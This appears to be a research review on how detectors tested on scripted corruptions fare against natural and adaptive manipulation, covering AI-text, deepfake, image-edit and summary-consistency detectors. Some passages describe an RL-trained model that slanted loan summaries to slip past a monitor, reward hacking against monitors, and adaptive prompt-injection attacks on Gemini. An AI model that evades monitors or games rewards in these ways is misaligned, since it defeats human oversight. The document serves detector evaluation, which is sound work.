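# Do Detectors Tested on Synthetic Corruptions Catch Adaptive and Naturally Arising Manipulation?

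## What a detector's test score measures

A manipulation detector estimates whether an essay, a news claim, a transcript or an AI model is faulty or has been tampered with. Universities use detectors to find coursework that a language model wrote. AI developers use them to find transcripts in which a model cheated on its task. Security researchers build them to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

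Before anyone relies on a detector, its developers test it on examples whose true status they know. Very often they make the faulty examples themselves, for instance by swapping a name in a true article or asking a language model for an essay with a plain prompt. In use, the detector must handle faults that nobody planned, and sometimes submissions from people who have studied it and choose what to submit accordingly. A high score on the developers' own faulty examples may or may not predict how well it will do on these.

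### Scores, thresholds and flags

Most detectors score each case, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags everything above it. A lower threshold catches more manipulated cases but also flags more clean ones.

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of manipulated cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. False-positive rates can differ widely between detectors at the same threshold. On *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, three detectors each flagged less than 1% of real photographs at the default threshold of 0.5, while another flagged more than half.

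Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it has a simple meaning, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random manipulated case and S⁻ the score of a random clean one. It is the probability that the manipulated case scores higher, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

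The drawback of AUROC is that it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would use. Suppose detector A scores 2% of clean documents above every manipulated document and the other 98% below every manipulated document. Its AUROC is 0.98. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean documents, detector A catches nothing, because any threshold low enough to catch a manipulated document also flags at least 2% of clean ones. Detector B scores 98% of manipulated documents above every clean document and the other 2% below every clean document. Its AUROC is also 0.98, but it catches 98% of manipulated documents at the same false-alarm limit.

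For this reason many papers now report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR). The tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of clean cases, and reports the recall at that threshold. Anti-virus vendors use a measure of this kind, according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023). *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) recorded the same shift in AI-text detection and explained that two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can differ substantially in quality for users.

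Real detectors show the effect too. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) tested the detector FastDetectGPT on text taken directly from a language model. It had an AUROC of 0.990 and caught 91% of the AI text at 1% FPR. On human text that a language model had rewritten, its AUROC was still 0.874, but it caught only 31% of the rewritten text at 1% FPR.

AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate can move in opposite directions. Gao studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. Gao retrained a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, aiming to improve it specifically at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false positives, recall rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false positives than before. Choosing the probe with the higher AUROC would therefore have been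 a mistake at the 10% limit, although the retraining reduced recall when the limit was 5%.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. A monitor that reads an AI agent's work step by step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a clean transcript has a 5% chance of being flagged and the steps are independent, a ten-step transcript has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one flag. Gao points out that more data on single steps cannot correct the mistake of treating the per-step rate as the rate for a whole transcript. A threshold's false-positive rate also changes when the clean material changes. The stored threshold for the text detector in *MELD* (2026) was intended to give 1% false alarms, but it gave 5.5% on short validation texts and 0.3% on a separate evaluation set.

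### What the operator sees

In a hypothetical example, a detector screens 10,000 documents, of which 200 are manipulated. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it wrongly flags 98 of the 9,800 clean documents. Its recall was 95% in testing but is 30% on the manipulated documents that occur in practice.

| | Recall as tested (95%) | Recall in use (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated documents caught | 190 | 60 |
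| Manipulated documents missed | 10 | 140 |
| False alarms | 98 | 98 |
| Total flags | 288 | 158 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66% | 38% |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, drops from about two in three to fewer than two in five. A reviewer who checks every flag will notice this drop, but the 140 missed documents are harder to notice because they are among 9,842 unflagged ones that nobody reads again. An operator who expected 288 flags and got 158 might reasonably conclude that there was less manipulation than feared.

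Precision also depends on how common manipulation is, which does not affect AUROC. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a hypothetical defence against impersonation on calls that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. About 48% of its interventions are justified if 1% of calls are attacks, 8% if 0.1% are, and less than 1% if 0.01% are. Similarly, *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that when few respondents use AI, a screener should expect to inspect several genuine respondents for each AI submission found.

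### Scripted, natural and selected cases

A recall figure is always recall on some particular set of manipulated cases, and such sets come about in very different ways.

A scripted corruption is a fault that the tester makes with a fixed rule, prompt or recipe. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests language models as reviewers of chip designs, and for one of its test sets a program altered a single operator in each correct design. A natural case is a fault that arose in ordinary use or training, without the tester asking for it. Most of the bugs in the paper's main test set are natural, produced by AI code generators in attempts to write correct designs.

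In writing, the natural case is harder to define, because people mix their own words with a model's in many ways. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write more than 350 texts in an editor that logged every edit, prompt and model suggestion. They compared these logs with existing datasets, which were typically made by polishing human text with a model or inserting AI passages into it. They concluded that the existing datasets do not represent natural co-writing. The people in their own study used the AI in natural ways, but their reasons for using it were less natural, because they were writing in timed sessions and had to choose from set topics for many of the texts.

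Other cases reach the detector only because something has selected them for getting past it. The obvious source is an adaptive adversary, an opponent who uses knowledge of the detector, or feedback from it, to choose what to submit. Someone who takes money to make AI essays pass, and who checks each one against the detector before handing it over, is an adaptive adversary. A student who writes a draft and asks a language model to improve its fluency is not. Perrone and Romano use this student to explain why rewriting need not be an attack. The student has no wish to evade anything and may not know that the detector exists, and the essay can slip past it all the same. (Perrone and Romano produced their own rewrites with a fixed prompt, so strictly speaking the 31% above is recall on a scripted imitation of the student's case.)

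Selection against a detector doesn't require an opponent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of the stick insect, whose body deceives predators without the insect intending it. Their closest AI example is a model trained with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the loan decisions. The data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor, a model that checks another model's output for misbehaviour, penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. Smith and colleagues suspect this was a trained reflex rather than a plan to deceive, but say it would take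 further investigation to tell.

Any process that favours high-scoring outputs creates this kind of optimisation pressure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that training reorganises a model's behaviour around whatever the evaluator measures, and that whatever the evaluator fails to measure remains open to exploitation. Consistent with this, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training, and that monitors with purely random errors held up better because random errors leave no pattern to learn.

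"Natural" therefore describes where a fault came from, and "adaptive" describes how it was selected. No one asked for the slanted loan summaries, although the researchers had built the bias into the data. The summaries were also adaptive, because training favored those that got past the monitor. A tester who runs an automated attack on their own detector gets cases that are both scripted and adaptive.

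### The validation gap

The validation gap is the difference between a detector's performance on its validation set and its performance in use. The validation set is the set of examples on which the developers tested the detector. In the 10,000-document example, the gap is 65 percentage points of recall.

The difference in detection between real and scripted faults is hard to measure cleanly because the two usually appear in different material. Mahmud avoided this problem by using 42 chip designs for which both a real bug and a scripted one were available. Twelve AI reviewers missed a combined 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 scripted ones. The gap in recall is modest (94.4% against 98.2%), but the reviewers missed about three times as many real bugs. The false-positive rates were nearly equal (22% against 21%), as expected, because the clean designs were the same.

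Scores can also be higher on real cases than on synthetic ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compared AI agents on faults injected into data pipelines and on real incidents, and the two stronger models found the root cause more often in the real incidents. The best model found it 70% of the time in real incidents and 43% of the time with injected faults. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, but three models and ten real incidents are thin evidence. Scripted tests may be better for ranking detectors than for predicting how well any of them will perform.

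Ho and colleagues treat the step from benchmark to use as a question of external validity, meaning whether performance under one set of conditions is informative about performance under another. They study deepfakes, which are synthetic imitations of a person's face or voice. Deepfake detectors look for traces of the generating process, such as spatial irregularities, characteristic frequency patterns, flicker between frames or implausible blinking. A benchmark score carries over only if current generators still leave those traces and the traces survive transmission to the viewer. Newer generators suppress the flicker and can imitate blinking. Video-call software and social networks then compress the video, which can degrade the remaining traces. Both problems can affect the same clip, so the losses may compound. The argument is conceptual and relies on other people's tests across datasets,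 but it sensibly places the burden on anyone who claims that a detector works in use to show results under the generators and channels of that use.

They also warn that, even with this gap closed, a detector could correctly recognise a fake call and still not prevent the fraud if the warning comes after the money has gone or the recipient ignores it. In an attempted impersonation of a Ferrari executive, a question that relied on shared knowledge stopped the fraud.

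Testers still have good reasons to use scripted cases, which are easy to produce and let anyone repeat the test with the same recipe. Public reports of deepfake fraud are few, lack full transcripts and do not allow systematic sampling, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Most importantly, testers know where a planted fault is, but they can't be sure that a natural case contains a fault at all. When Mahmud audited the real bugs, six of the 120 "buggy" designs turned out to be functionally correct and to have failed their tests because of simulator quirks. Those six had accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers seemed to miss.

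Some testers check whether their planted faults look real. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which plants gaps in descriptions of research ideas, asked human annotators whether each gap could plausibly arise in actual research, and reports that the planted gaps keep the key properties of natural ones. This check is useful, but even if each fault is plausible, the mix of faults can still differ from what occurs naturally. *DataTrace* cautions against assuming that its injected faults match the natural distribution.

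When a detector is tested on deception by AI models, even the labels are uncertain. Researchers often obtain their examples by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it was a secret service agent concealing a security breach from the president. The model replied with a false statement and many stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. The statement certainly contradicts the facts in the prompt, but the scenario doesn't establish whether the model was trying to deceive anyone or was writing fiction on request.

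## Why a score on scripted corruptions may not carry over

Recall on scripted faults can differ from recall in use for five reasons, and several can affect the same test. The label may be uncertain, as in the secret-agent scenario. The script may produce the wrong mix of faults, leave traces that the detector learns instead of the fault, or make faults that are more blatant than real ones. Finally, an opponent or a training process may favor faults that the detector misses.

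### The wrong mix of faults

A detector's overall recall is the average of its recall on each type of fault, weighted by how common each type is:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where wᵢ is the share of faults that belong to type i and rᵢ is the detector's recall on that type. Suppose a tester plants wrong names and wrong dates in news articles, and the detector catches 95% of them. In real articles, names and dates make up only 20% of the errors, and the detector catches 30% of the rest, such as quotations taken out of context. Its recall in use is then 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.43. The detector is as good at names and dates as the test indicated, but most of the errors it meets are of other kinds, a mismatch that also affects tests of real fact-checking systems.

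*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) tested detectors on photographs in which an AI model had replaced one region and every other pixel was original. The detector B-Free caught 99% of edits that covered more than 40% of the picture, but only 51% of edits that covered less than 5%. About 76% of the edits covered a fifth of the picture or less. B-Free caught 56% of these and 96% of the larger ones, so its overall recall was about 0.76 × 0.56 + 0.24 × 0.96 = 0.66. A tester whose script made only edits covering more than 40% of the picture would have reported a recall of 0.99. B-Free's headline accuracy of 81% also makes this weakness hard to see, because half of the test pictures were genuine and B-Free classified nearly all of those correctly.

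Adding scripted corruptions to a test helps only if they differ in kind from those already in it. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured how much accuracy 21 ordinary image classifiers lost under each of 40 scripted corruptions, such as blur, noise and rotation. They sorted the corruptions into six categories. The losses under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different categories. A classifier's loss under one kind of blur therefore helps predict its loss under another kind, but is little help in predicting its loss under rotation.

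They then assembled random benchmarks of six changes each and compared results on them with results on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs showing objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The average correlation was 0.70 when the six changes came from only two categories, and 0.76 when each came from a different category. The improvement is small, but it appeared on every natural test set they used for this comparison.

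### Traces left by the script

A script that replaces names in articles might leave a double space wherever it makes a change. A detector trained on its output could learn to flag double spaces. It would then score perfectly on a test set made by the same script, even though it could not recognise a wrong name.

Nebioglu and colleagues found a subtler trace of this kind in inpainting, where a user marks a region of a photograph and an AI model fills it with new content. The dominant method compresses the whole picture with an encoder, generates the new content in compressed form, and rebuilds the whole picture with a decoder. The compression loses fine detail, including camera sensor noise. Pixels far from the edit therefore change slightly, so a detector can flag the picture without using the edited region.

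To test whether detectors do this, the researchers restored the original pixels everywhere outside the edited region of each inpainted picture, which they call inpainting exchange. The AI-generated content is unchanged, so a detector that recognises such content should still flag the picture. They compared the effect of this exchange with that of three standard corruptions (blur, a spot of light and JPEG compression) on two commercial services, Hive and Sightengine, and on the academic detector Corvi2023. Half the pictures in each test were genuine, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

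| Accuracy | Hive | Sightengine | Corvi2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inpainting | 91.4% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| With blur | 90.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% |
| With a spot of light | 89.5% | 78.0% | 92.4% |
| With JPEG compression | 88.5% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| After inpainting exchange | 54.8% | 55.5% | 55.4% |

The three standard corruptions barely affected Hive. Sightengine lost 10 to 23 percentage points but stayed well above chance. The exchange brought all three detectors close to chance. Hive's recall fell from 83% to 10%, but 94% of its remaining flags were correct, so an operator who checked only the flags would have seen little sign of the drop.

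Further tests identified the cause. Corvi2023 was detecting the processing by the encoder and decoder, which always accompanies generated content in its usual test pictures. It flagged 1% of genuine photographs, but 91% of genuine photographs that had passed through the encoder and decoder with no generated content added. When the researchers took standard inpainted pictures and replaced the generated region with real pixels, leaving the processed background in place, the share it flagged barely changed, from 89% to 88%. When they kept the generated region and restored the background, the share fell to 11%.

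The exchange is a scripted corruption, not an adaptive attack, because it treats every picture the same way, needs no access to the detector and uses no feedback from it. Blur and compression had failed to expose the weakness because they degrade the trace without restoring the original detail. Some ordinary editing software already preserves the original background, and Corvi2023 was only 57% to 58% accurate on the output of three such tools, so people can evade the detector without meaning to.

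A classifier trained on standard inpainting scored 95% on pictures of that kind but 57% on exchanged ones. Retraining it on exchanged pictures raised the second score only to 67%. The generated region contains some usable evidence, but much less than the background had seemed to provide.

The problem extends beyond inpainting. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the field, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn that detectors of synthetic images may learn to detect how files were handled or how a dataset was built, rather than whether an image is synthetic.

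### Faults that are too easy

In a news report, a death toll changed from 12 to 1,200 is much easier to catch than one changed from 12 to 14. A detector tested only on changes as obvious as the first will look better than it is.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem since the 1970s and call it spectrum bias or the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how it arises in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many conditions lie on a continuum, with a cut-off that separates the ill from the healthy. Because measurements contain some error, tests mostly misclassify people close to the cut-off. A study that recruits patients from a hospital and healthy controls from somewhere else includes few such people. For example, a pregnancy test would look better in a study at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community. Most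 women at the clinic are either clearly pregnant or are friends and relatives who are very likely not, whereas some women in the community are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

A hypothetical test for bacterial infection shows how large the effect could be. In a study of hospital patients with infections and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity (recall) is 97% and its false-positive rate is 3%. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its false-positive rate is 8%. If one patient in ten has an infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time using the study's figures and 50% of the time using the general population's.

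Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, measured the effect across 184 published studies of 218 medical tests. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which in the terms used for detectors is

DOR = [recall ÷ (1 − recall)] ÷ [FPR ÷ (1 − FPR)],

where FPR is the false-positive rate. Studies that compared diseased people with a separate control group gave odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5. This is a smaller exaggeration than it sounds. A test with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an odds ratio of 81. A test with a third of that, 27, could have 84% recall and a 16% false-positive rate.

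The size of the bias also varies a good deal, so no standard correction factor can turn a result on easy cases into a prediction for ordinary ones. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), which covered 487 studies, found the highest estimates where researchers had compared severe cases with healthy controls. The ratio was 4.9, but its confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, which is compatible with no exaggeration. In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, pooled sensitivity was 89% in selected groups of patients and 85% in unselected ones, with overlapping intervals. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that the test's measured accuracy did not materially change when studies with obvious control groups were left out.

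Controls, like cases, can be too easy to classify. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a blood marker used to diagnose heart failure can also rise in kidney failure, which healthy volunteers don't have. The equivalent for an image detector is a genuine photograph that has been through an encoder and decoder. Corvi2023 had a false-positive rate of 1% on untouched photographs and 91% on photographs processed this way.

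### The wrong label

A newspaper's picture editor wants to know whether a photograph misrepresents an event. A detector that looks for AI processing may flag an accurate photograph cleaned up with AI noise reduction, and pass an unedited photograph with a false caption. Both results could be correct according to the test set's labels. Jia and colleagues suggest that a picture should count as synthetic only if AI generation materially changed the property that matters for the user's purpose. The same file can then be synthetic for one user and authentic for another, so a single test score cannot measure the detector's accuracy for both.

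Scripted edits can also fail to create the fault they are labelled with. Suppose a report correctly says that more than 100 people attended a meeting, and a script changes "more than 100" to "more than 90". The altered sentence is still true, so a detector that doesn't flag it is correct, but the test counts this as a miss.

Natural cases avoid this problem only if someone establishes the truth about them independently of the detector. Operators often investigate the cases a detector flags and assume the others are clean, so every missed manipulation counts as a correct decision. Similarly, doctors in some medical studies confirm positive test results with one procedure and negative results with another. Lijmer and colleagues found that these studies gave odds ratios 2.2 times as high as studies that used the same procedure for everyone. Odds ratios were 1.3 times as high when the person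 making the final diagnosis already knew the test result as when they did not.

### Selection of what gets through

The comparison with medicine fails when people can respond to the detector. Once they learn what it catches, they can change how they manipulate cases. A disease doesn't change its symptoms in response to the test a hospital uses, so once researchers have measured a medical test on the patients doctors will use it for, the result should hold until the patients or the illness change for some other reason.

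Even a crude form of selection has a large effect. Suppose a detector catches each attempt with probability 0.9, and attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 0.65 for ten attempts. Without feedback, ten versions of a document are of little use to an attacker. Submitting one at random succeeds with probability 0.1, and submitting all ten will produce about nine flags, which may be enough to expose the attacker. But an attacker who can see the detector's verdicts before submitting can try all ten and hand over only one that passed. About 65% of such attackers will have a version that gets through, although the detector's recall on single attempts is still 90%. To keep the figure below 10%, the detector would need to catch about 99% of single attempts.

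Independence is only an approximation, and it can be wrong in either direction. Ten versions of one essay have a lot in common, so a detector that catches one may well catch them all. In the extreme case, the detector catches every version of 90% of essays and no version of the other 10%. Its recall on single attempts is still 0.9, but only 10% of attackers succeed because making more versions doesn't help. However, an attacker who learns from each failure will make later attempts better than the first, which can raise the success rate above 65%.

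*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested eight defences against hidden instructions in material that an AI system reads. The researchers tried three attack methods against each defence, comparing an adaptive version, which took the defence into account, with one that did not. The adaptive version was at least as successful in 16 of the 24 comparisons. It did worse in the other eight, possibly because the defended model gave the attack's search procedure a poor signal to follow, even though a better attack could still have succeeded. A detector's success against an adaptive attack may therefore only show that the attack was weak.

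Reinforcement learning can apply the same kind of selection without any attacker, as it did with the slanted loan summaries.

The usual way of reporting robustness takes no account of selection. For an image classifier f, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives the standard definition as an average over a set C of corruptions:

E over c in C of Pr[f(c(x)) = y],

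where x is a picture, y its correct label and c(x) the corrupted picture. Jia and colleagues argue that a detector intended for deployment should be judged by its worst result in any relevant environment, not only by its average. They write this as

R_rob(f) = sup over e of R_e(f),

where R_e(f) is the average error in environment e, and "sup" picks out the largest. An environment is a combination of image generator, subject matter, later processing and means of capture.

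The two standards can favour different detectors. On one benchmark that Jia and colleagues report, the detectors DRCT and GramNet had overall accuracies of 89.6% and 75.4%. On re-digitised pictures, meaning those captured again from a screen or a print, DRCT fell to 64.3% while GramNet scored 79.5%. An operator who receives many photographs of screens should therefore prefer GramNet, despite its lower overall score.

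An adaptive adversary can get more documents past a detector than the miss rate for the worst single kind of change suggests, because the adversary can choose a different change for each document. Suppose a detector misses 10% of manipulated documents under each of three kinds of rewording, so the average and worst miss rates are both 10%. An adversary who tries all three on every document gets 30% of them through if the detector misses different documents each time, but only 10% if it misses the same ones. We can't tell which is the case from separate miss rates for the three rewordings.

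### When scripted tests should transfer

Researchers on image recognition were asking how far results on scripted corruptions carry over to natural ones well before the current detectors existed. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind the standard ImageNet test set. Classifiers that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too, so raw accuracy mixed robustness with general skill. The researchers separated the two with a measure they called effective robustness:

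ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new test that one would expect of an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy.

Effective robustness to scripted corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes calculated to mislead a classifier, the correlation was −0.05. Taori and colleagues cautioned that this result concerns averages over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural performance better than others, but none did so consistently.

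Later work has found better agreement in some settings. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that label every part of a street scene. Across models, average performance under 15 scripted corruptions correlated at 0.76 with performance in real bad weather and at night. These scores aren't adjusted for how good each model is on clean pictures, so part of the agreement may come from better models doing better everywhere. For the same reason, they can't be compared directly with the figures from Taori and colleagues.

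The agreement also depended heavily on the type of corruption. It was 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 for night, which was simulated with scripted changes in brightness. Scripted snow predicted performance in real snow well even though the two look different to people, and scripted frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than scripted fog did. How realistic a planted fault looks to a person is evidently a poor guide to how useful it is in a test.

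A test that uses only scripted corruptions can also miss an improvement. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP-family models were more robust than standard classifiers to natural changes in the pictures but not to synthetic ones.

How well scripted corruptions predict failures also depends on severity. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used them to predict which pictures a classifier would get wrong after someone photographed them again from a screen or a print. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the pictures by the classifier's average confidence in the right answer under 18 scripted conditions. Under mild conditions, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints, compared with 58% and 36% when the ranking used confidence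 on the clean picture. Under the most extreme print conditions, the scripted ranking had an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance.

A score on scripted corruptions is most likely to carry over when the tester can reproduce the process that causes the natural fault. JPEG compression is easy to reproduce because the tester can run the same software that compresses pictures in ordinary use. If the process is less well understood, the script should at least cover the main types of natural fault at similar levels of severity, and the tester needs to know how common each type is or report recall separately for each. The clean examples must go through the same handling as the manipulated ones, so that the detector cannot use differences in handling to tell them apart. The label must mark the fault that the user cares about. Mahmud's comparison of real and scripted bugs in the same chip designs met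 several of these conditions, and the gap in recall was modest.

All of this assumes that nobody chooses cases based on what the detector misses. If someone does, a test script can overstate recall even if it matches last year's natural faults perfectly, because people have the most reason to stop submitting the kinds of cases the detector caught last year.

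## Fact-checkers on planted errors, real errors and revised disinformation

AI-written news summaries allow a close comparison of planted and real errors, because summarisers make many mistakes and readers can check them against the source article. A summary is factually consistent if the article supports everything in it, even if the article itself is false. A summary that adds a true fact from elsewhere is inconsistent.

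### How FactCC makes its errors

In 2019 researchers had no large collection of summaries with labelled errors, and paying people to label one would have been expensive. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, instead wrote a program to generate errors and trained a detector called FactCC on them. They chose the kinds of error after studying the output of the summarisers of the day and finding that most mistakes involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns.

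The program takes a sentence from a news article and treats it as a one-sentence summary, which must be consistent with the article because it comes from it. It also makes a consistent paraphrase by translating the sentence into another language and back. It then applies four rules that change the meaning. Suppose the sentence is "Ann Carter said she had closed 12 libraries", and the article also mentions a man called Tom Reid and a group of 30 schools.

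| Change | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ann Carter said she had closed 12 libraries. | Consistent |
| Paraphrase | Ann Carter announced that she had shut 12 libraries. | Consistent |
| Name swap | Tom Reid said she had closed 12 libraries. | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | Ann Carter said she had closed 30 libraries. | Inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | Ann Carter said he had closed 12 libraries. | Inconsistent |
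| Negation | Ann Carter said she had not closed 12 libraries. | Inconsistent |

The program also repeats or deletes words at random ("she had had closed") without changing the label, so that the detector learns not to treat clumsy wording as a factual error.

Some of the planted errors are easy to spot. The program picks replacement names at random from a single group of people, places and institutions. In one of the paper's examples, the football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a detector could reject without reading the article.

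FactCC is a version of BERT, a language model that researchers can train to classify text. It takes in a whole article and one sentence of a summary, and classifies the sentence as consistent or inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues trained it on about a million examples from the program. They then tested it on 503 sentences that ten real summarisers had written and that the researchers had labelled by hand. Its balanced accuracy was 74%. Balanced accuracy gives errors and clean cases equal weight however common each is:

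balanced accuracy = ½ × [recall + (1 − FPR)].

Guessing would score 50%. A score of 74% is less useful than it may sound when errors are uncommon. If 14% of sentences contain errors and a detector has 74% recall and a 26% false-positive rate, only about a third of the sentences it flags will contain errors.

Still, training on planted errors did help FactCC detect real ones. The same BERT model scored only 52% when trained instead on either of two standard datasets of human-made examples from related tasks. In one test case, an article quoted the publicist Angela Moore saying that the guitarist B.B. King was at home resting, and the summariser wrote that Moore was at home resting. This error is close to a name swap, and a variant of FactCC that also highlights the suspect words caught it. Most of the detector's mistakes involved common-sense errors by the summariser, which Kryściński and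 colleagues describe as easy for people to spot but hard to turn into a rule.

### Errors that swaps cannot imitate

FactCC's swaps take names and numbers from the article itself, so they produce intrinsic errors, which misrepresent information in the article. Extrinsic errors add information that the article does not contain. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) illustrates the difference with an article about a court case over Apple's advertising in Australia. The article names a lawyer, Paul Anastassiou, and a phone network, Telstra. A summary that mentions "Paul Telstra" has an intrinsic error, while one in which Apple holds a press conference has an extrinsic error, because the article mentions no press conference.

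To find out which kind real summarisers make, Goyal and Durrett marked the errors in 100 summaries by BART, then a leading summariser, trained on the XSum dataset. XSum consists of BBC articles and uses the first sentence of each as its summary. Of BART's errors, 60% were extrinsic. The training data help to explain this. An earlier study found that about 75% of XSum's reference summaries contained errors or unsupported material, so a model trained on them learns to add information that isn't in the article.

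By contrast, in one sample of summaries from systems trained on CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset, only 14% contained errors, and most of these were intrinsic. They typically arose when the summariser shortened a sentence or merged two. One summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

Goyal and Durrett then tested whether detectors trained on synthetic errors could find the real ones. They created one set of synthetic data with FactCC's rules. For the other, they had a paraphrasing model reword correct summaries and kept its tenth-best attempt, assuming that a low-ranked paraphrase is more likely to contain a mistake. They labelled any new information in the paraphrase as an error. These errors should resemble a summariser's mistakes more than random swaps do, because a language model produces them.

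They trained three detectors on each kind. One judges a whole summary, as FactCC does. Another, called DAE (dependency arc entailment), checks pairs of grammatically linked words and flags a summary if any link fails. For example, a link between "arrested" and "games" fails if the police arrested people at the games. The third, DAE-Weak, works the same way but learns from labels on whole summaries, which don't show which words are wrong. For comparison, Goyal and Durrett also trained all three on 2,000 XSum examples in which people had marked the errors. The table gives balanced accuracy for XSum.

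| Training data | Test data | Whole summary | DAE | DAE-Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | New swaps | 96.1% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| Swaps | Real errors | 50.9% | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | New low-ranked paraphrases | 97.9% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | Real errors | 54.2% | 53.0% | 51.6% |
| Human labels | Real errors | 65.6% | 78.7% | 70.9% |

Every detector trained on synthetic errors scored at least 94% on new errors of the same kind but close to chance on real ones. The 2,000 human-labelled examples were far more useful than the 40,000 or more synthetic ones. Errors made by a language model were meant to be more realistic than swaps, but they were hardly better for training.

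The wrong mix of errors explains part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose a detector misses every extrinsic error, catches every intrinsic one and raises no false alarms. If 40% of the faulty summaries contain only intrinsic errors, its balanced accuracy is 70%. The detectors trained on swaps scored 51% to 54%, so they must also have missed many intrinsic errors or flagged many correct summaries.

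On CNN/DailyMail the gap was smaller. Detectors trained on synthetic errors scored 91% to 98% on new synthetic errors and 64% to 77% on real ones, and here the swaps worked better than the paraphrases. As training went on, accuracy on synthetic errors rose steadily while accuracy on real errors jumped up and down, so a developer who kept the version with the best synthetic score could easily have kept one that did poorly on real errors.

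However, real errors are not always better training data. The best detector trained on human-labelled XSum summaries scored 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, while the best detector trained on swaps scored 76.7%. Goyal and Durrett got better results when they changed the summariser but kept the dataset. They trained DAE on XSum summaries from some summarisers and tested it on summaries from another. Its accuracy was 74% to 85%, about the same as when its training data included the summariser under test. All these summarisers had learned from the same articles and reference summaries, so they may have made similar mistakes.

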